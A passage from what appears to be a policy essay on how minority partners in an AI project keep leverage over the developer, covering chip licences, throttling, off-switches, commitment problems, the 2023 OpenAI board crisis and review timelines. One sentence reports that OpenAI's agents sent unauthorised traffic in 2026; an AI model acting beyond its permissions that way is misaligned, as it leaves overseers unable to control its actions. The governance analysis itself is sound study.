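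The act would let the government locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, plans a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If Washington alone issued those licences, the United States would gain a veto over its partners' machines without giving them one over its own. Ansari expects many states to reject this concentration of power, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share it. Partners who want a share of control over licensing should ask for it while the system is still a draft.

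*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that slows AI work by degrees. It argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. A partner worried about the March run might hesitate to end it but be willing to halve its speed for two weeks while testers looked at the results.

### Data centres in several countries

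Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to off-switches to guard against an American takeover. Spreading out the data centres would help even without special chips. Germany, for example, could close one on its own territory by getting a court order and having the power company cut the electricity. But each country could stop only its own share. If all eight partners closed theirs, the United States would still have half the machines, and a training run planned for four months might take about eight. The partners could therefore cause a delay, which could be valuable, but they couldn't veto the run.

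The off-switches therefore matter most for the American half, where the partners have no police. Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one could, the first row of the earlier table applies, with a 61% chance that at least one key is in the wrong hands. Requiring any three founders to act together would cut the chance that enough keys are in the wrong hands to about 5%, and three founders would almost always be available in an emergency.

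If the United States seized the sites, a switch that American staff had to operate would be useless. An expiring licence would work better if the sealed hardware resisted tampering, but it would not stop training immediately. With a three-month licence, the United States could keep training for up to three months after the partners refused to renew. A one-week licence would cut that to a week, but a four-month run would then need about 17 renewals, and a late renewal could interrupt expensive work.

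None of these switches can recall a copied model. Petrie and colleagues would encrypt the weights so that only approved devices could run them, which would make a copy much less useful to a thief. But if a usable copy reached ordinary machines, closing every data centre in the project would not affect it. The partners should therefore hold keys to the start of the March run and to every transfer of the finished weights, as well as the power to switch the machines off.

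## When does a minority partner keep its influence?

The hardware that could enforce a developer's promises mostly doesn't exist yet, so for now a partner has to rely on the developer's own reasons for keeping them. The developer has a good reason while it needs the partner's chips or money, but the partner's influence is harder to keep once the developer needs neither.

### A promise that holds for a year

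Suppose that honouring a partner's rights costs the executive $20 million a year in delays and abandoned plans. The partner supplies chips, and its withdrawal would cost the executive $30 million this year. By next year the project will have enough chips from elsewhere, so withdrawal would cost only $5 million.

This year the executive keeps its word, because 20 is less than 30. Next year it saves 15 by breaking its word. This can happen even if the chief executive sincerely promised the partner a say over the March run and every later run.

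A partner that expects this should ask now for something lasting, but what it can get is limited. Suppose the executive would lose 30 this year and 5 in each later year if the partner left now. In the table, later losses count the same as present ones.

| Length of the deal | Cost of losing the partner now | Cost of honouring its full rights | Most that a lasting right could cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
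| 1 year | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 years | 35 | 40 | 17.5 |
| 5 years | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 years | 75 | 200 | 7.5 |

Over five years, the executive would rather lose the partner than honour the partner's full rights, but it would still accept a lighter right whose burden was less than 10 a year. The partner may therefore do best to trade a burdensome right that will soon be worthless, such as a veto over every run, for a lighter one that lasts, such as inspectors with access to the records.

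The lighter right still needs enforcement. If it costs the executive 9 a year, the executive will want to drop it next year, when losing the partner costs only 5. If the executive has deposited money with a bank it does not control, and forfeits 5 for each year it breaks the deal, then breaking the deal costs 10, which is more than the 9 it costs to keep it.

The example leaves out some things that matter in practice. A partner that withdraws also hurts itself, perhaps by losing its best customer, so the executive may not believe its threat to withdraw. An executive that expects to need new partners later also has a reputation to protect, so it would lose more than 5 by breaking a promise.

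### Why a partner may leave too early

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how it can start a war that both sides would have been better off avoiding.

Suppose two states divide 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of that. If they fight today, the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning everything that's left, so fighting is worth 54 a year to it (60% of 90). Next year its chance will fall to 40%. The rising state could then get 54 by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves at most 46 for the declining one. Even if the rising state hands over the whole 100 this year, the declining state does better by attacking now, as long as it cares enough about later years.

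If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 55%, the rising state could get 40.5 by fighting. That would leave up to 59.5 for the declining state, more than the 54 it could win in a war, so peace could hold. With these numbers, the bargain breaks down once the drop exceeds about 11 percentage points. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

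A partner's withdrawal is much milder than a war, but the logic is similar. A chip supplier that expects to be no longer needed within a year may cut off deliveries now, even though both sides would gain if it stayed. If its importance declined slowly, the two sides could keep adjusting the deal.

Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives one up has less to bargain with next time. In his model, small concessions need not lead to war, but a concession that suddenly shifts enough power does. A partner that gives the project AI chips in exchange for its rights is also handing over its bargaining power, so it should deliver the chips in instalments.

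Powell's argument is mathematical, with a few historical cases as illustrations. It explains how bargains can fail, but not how often they do. It also assumes that both sides know how their bargaining power will change. A partner that can't see how fast the developer is replacing its chips may stay until it has no leverage left.

### Promises that enforce themselves

Courts can usually enforce a contract between companies, but not one between a dictator and his generals. Scholars of dictatorship have therefore looked for bargains that both sides keep out of self-interest.

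Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help a dictator's allies to see what he is doing. But these bodies restrain him only while he is weak enough that his allies could credibly rebel. Boix and Svolik support this with historical cases and data on many dictatorships. If they are right, a review board can help partners notice a broken promise, but the partners still need the ability to punish it.

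Both sides may need to be strong for a minority partner to keep its influence. Roessler and Ohls's *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* finds that rival groups in weak states, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, share government when each could credibly threaten to retake the state if the other shut it out. The ruler shares power to avoid being overthrown, and is strong enough to deter the rival from seizing all of it. The closest equivalent in AI is a partner that could start a competing project and a developer that could survive the partner's departure. The United States and China fit that description much better than a developer and its minority shareholders do.

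A right also has to give its holder practical leverage. In *Accessing the State*, Meng uses a formal model to argue that institutions restrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state, and therefore power and resources of their own. A defence minister who commands the army can resist the ruler in a way that a member of a party committee cannot. Similarly, a partner whose engineers help run the data centre is harder to ignore than one whose representative attends a quarterly meeting.

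*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) brings these theories together. Under its definition, a deal shares power only if its terms ensure that breaking it would hurt the ruler. Many ruling parties probably can't hurt a ruler who breaks a deal, because they have no independent base and don't outlive their founding leader. Some oil-rich Gulf monarchies give their citizens well-paid public jobs, which shares money but not power. A developer that paid its partners dividends and sold them cheap access to its models would be doing much the same.

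Meng and colleagues give three conditions for a ruler to share power. The other side must be able to punish him if he refuses, it must be willing to leave him alone if he agrees, and he must be willing to accept losing power and money.

It is hard to give a partner the means to defend itself without also giving it the means to attack. The Kurds' militia made it harder for Iraqi governments to break their promises of autonomy, but it also helped the Kurdish region become independent in practice when Baghdad was weak. A copy of the model weights would similarly protect a partner in an AI project. But the partner could also use it to compete with the developer, or fail to protect it from theft, so the developer would have a legitimate reason to refuse to share one.

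A ruler may also refuse to share power even when sharing would keep him safe. Jack Paine has shown in a formal model that a ruler may prefer to take everything while he can and risk losing it later. A chief executive who expects to build AGI within two years might think the same way about partners who could not cause trouble for five years.

Scholars disagree about how well these theories fit the evidence. Philip Roessler thinks sharing power in African governments often gave rivals a better chance of staging a coup, while Meng thinks it made governments more stable. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis 2020) notes that one pair of researchers counted nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, while another counted more than 30 in roughly the same period.

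Sambanis also criticises the data behind Graham and colleagues' study of democracies for rating Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as one of the best examples of inclusive power-sharing. The constitution still entitles Turkish Cypriots to a large share in government, but the island has been divided since 1974, and the internationally recognised government does not represent the Turkish north. A study based on written rules can therefore count rights that nobody can use.

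### What could make a right last

A partner keeps its leverage longer if it can withdraw its contribution. Merchants in medieval Europe could hide their wealth from the king, so many kings granted towns representation in parliament in return for taxes on trade. Meng and colleagues also cite the political scientist Wang, who found that Chinese officials enforce the law better in regions where foreign investors dominate, because foreign investors can withdraw their money more easily than local ones. This suggests that a partner should rent its chips to a project instead of selling them.

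A minority partner is also more likely to keep its influence if the developer's rights need regular renewal. After 1688 the English Parliament granted the king budgets for one year at a time. If they couldn't agree on a new budget, the old one did not continue, so the king had to come back every year. Expiring permission to train would work the same way, but only if the developer still has a reason to obey the rule once it owns all the chips it needs.

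If the partner has nothing to withhold, someone else has to enforce the arrangement. In the mid-20th century, the Democratic Party ran the US South as a set of one-party states, but it still judged that defying the Supreme Court's 1944 ban on whites-only primaries would do it more harm than complying. Foreign governments can also act as guarantors. *Bumps in the road ahead* describes the British and Irish governments as still as central as ever to Northern Ireland's power-sharing twenty years after the 1998 agreement. Their involvement has kept the arrangement going, but it also suggests that the local parties might not have sustained it alone.

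A guarantor is useful only if the executive can't easily weaken it. *Power sharing with weak institutions* (Powell, 2024) explains why a powerful elite struggles to commit itself to a deal where institutions are weak. Its opponents expect it to undermine the deal after signing, so they may refuse to sign. A developer could undermine an oversight deal by hiring away the inspectors or lobbying to cut their budget. A law with a well-funded agency behind it would probably outlast any contract, because the developer can't repeal it alone. Deposits, rented chips and expiring permits are weaker safeguards, but a partner can ask for them without waiting for a parliament to pass a law.

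### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor could outvote it. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as OpenAI's president the same day. Microsoft heard of the decision only shortly before the public did.

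Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They said in the letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

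Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at that point, and Altman agreed to an investigation into what had happened.

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman. No court overruled them, and nobody had the votes to remove them. But the staff and Microsoft had leverage, because the staff could refuse to work for his successor and Microsoft could offer them jobs, computers and licensed access to much of OpenAI's technology. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the crisis had put at risk. The board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, without success.

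Some people conclude that legal control is useless against money and talent. Others blame the directors, who never gave the staff a detailed explanation. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the directors acted within their powers but did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI has not published the full review.

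Toner gave a different account in 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said the directors told almost nobody about their plan because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. On her account, the directors could not have acted without the secrecy that lost them the staff's support.

The board could not make Altman's dismissal last, but its legal power gave it something to bargain with. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and one of the directors who had dismissed him remained. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff on the board's side. But the directors would still have needed people willing to run the company without Altman, and nearly everyone who could do so had a good offer elsewhere.

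### What partners can withhold, and for how long

OpenAI's staff won in 2023 because the company could not build models without them. Other partners can withhold different things, and AI progress may weaken the leverage each one provides.

| Source of leverage | What withdrawal would stop | What may weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Future supplies of chips | Stockpiles; rival machines; AI that helps to design them |
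| Capital | The next data centre | Revenue from AI; other investors |
| Data-centre sites | Work at that site | Spare capacity in other countries |
| Talent | Much of the research | AI that does the research |
| Market access | Sales in one market | Profitable use of AI inside the company |
| Legal authority | Whatever the law covers | Government dependence on the developer; moving abroad |

Talent may be the first source of influence to weaken. If AI keeps taking over the work of building its successors, a letter from 700 researchers will put less pressure on a company than it did in 2023. Staff who act alone already have little leverage, because one resignation can draw attention to a danger but won't stop a training run. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast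 him with Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and stayed, although he puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

A partner that provides capital has the most influence before it spends the money. That influence can then fall quickly, as Microsoft's did with OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft had first declined to supply it, and that October it gave up this right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so Microsoft still has some leverage, but it can no longer threaten to leave OpenAI without a supplier.

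Anthropic's computing agreements, many of which run for years, may also shift power away from its early backers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that investors cannot take back what the company has already built, and that the rest of the money is a bet on speed. Investors in the next data centre can still refuse to pay, but they are more likely to object to a delayed training run than a rushed one. If Anthropic goes public, it could also raise money from thousands of shareholders without depending on any one of them.

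Chipmaking equipment should last longer as leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. Even a complete ban on sales of the machines would take effect slowly, because the chips for the March run are already in the data centre.

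Closing a market does little against a company that keeps its best model for its own research. Legal authority depends less than market access does on what the developer needs. When the US government told Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users, Anthropic complied, although it was technically able to keep serving them. That authority could weaken if the government comes to need the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments already regulate companies they depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. A government whose army and tax office rely on one company's models will hesitate to switch them off.

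### Time to build and time to check

A minority partner's leverage can expire, so it needs to learn about problems while it can still act on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new model generation. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review it planned in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

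Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and one team takes six months to check each. After two years, the developer has finished six models and the team has checked three. When the team finishes its third review, in month 22, the developer has already finished the fourth and fifth models and is close to finishing the sixth. A serious flaw in the third model may by then have passed into all three later models.

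Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unresolved questions "review debt" when the developer moves on to the next model without settling them. Under their approach, each developer would state in advance what it must finish before its next big step. They don't claim that checking must always be faster than building, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. For the March run, the developer's list might include an explanation of every serious incident with the previous model. A partner could then see in February what was still missing. If the partner's chips will matter for only four more months and a review takes six, the partner should use its leverage before the review ends.

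The best evidence that this delay matters is that OpenAI took two months in 2026 to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic. This is only one case, and it does not show how long a review should normally take.

The proposal also includes a test for any claimed power to stop a developer. The developer must give a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and evidence that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. If neither has happened, the developer should say so. A power that exists on paper can fail when it is needed. The Swiss financial regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse, but never its strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

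This test is good but incomplete, because OpenAI's old board would have passed it. Its directors used their strongest power on a known date and under their own names, but had to reverse the decision within five days. The test should therefore also cover how long a decision holds and what the people who oppose it can do.

The two clocks are easy to manipulate. A developer can start the first one late, or declare a review complete before the team understands the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to run both clocks, but until one exists, developers would time themselves. The researchers also concede that the theories they draw on don't prove that the measures will work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may have an interest in its adoption.

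Publishing the numbers would not stop a run either. The paper proposes a contract for that, and eventually a law. The contract's limits on training and release would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign did not fall behind. The paper predicts that even a signed contract would be weakest when it matters most, because a developer facing the loss of years of work could withdraw or move the work abroad.
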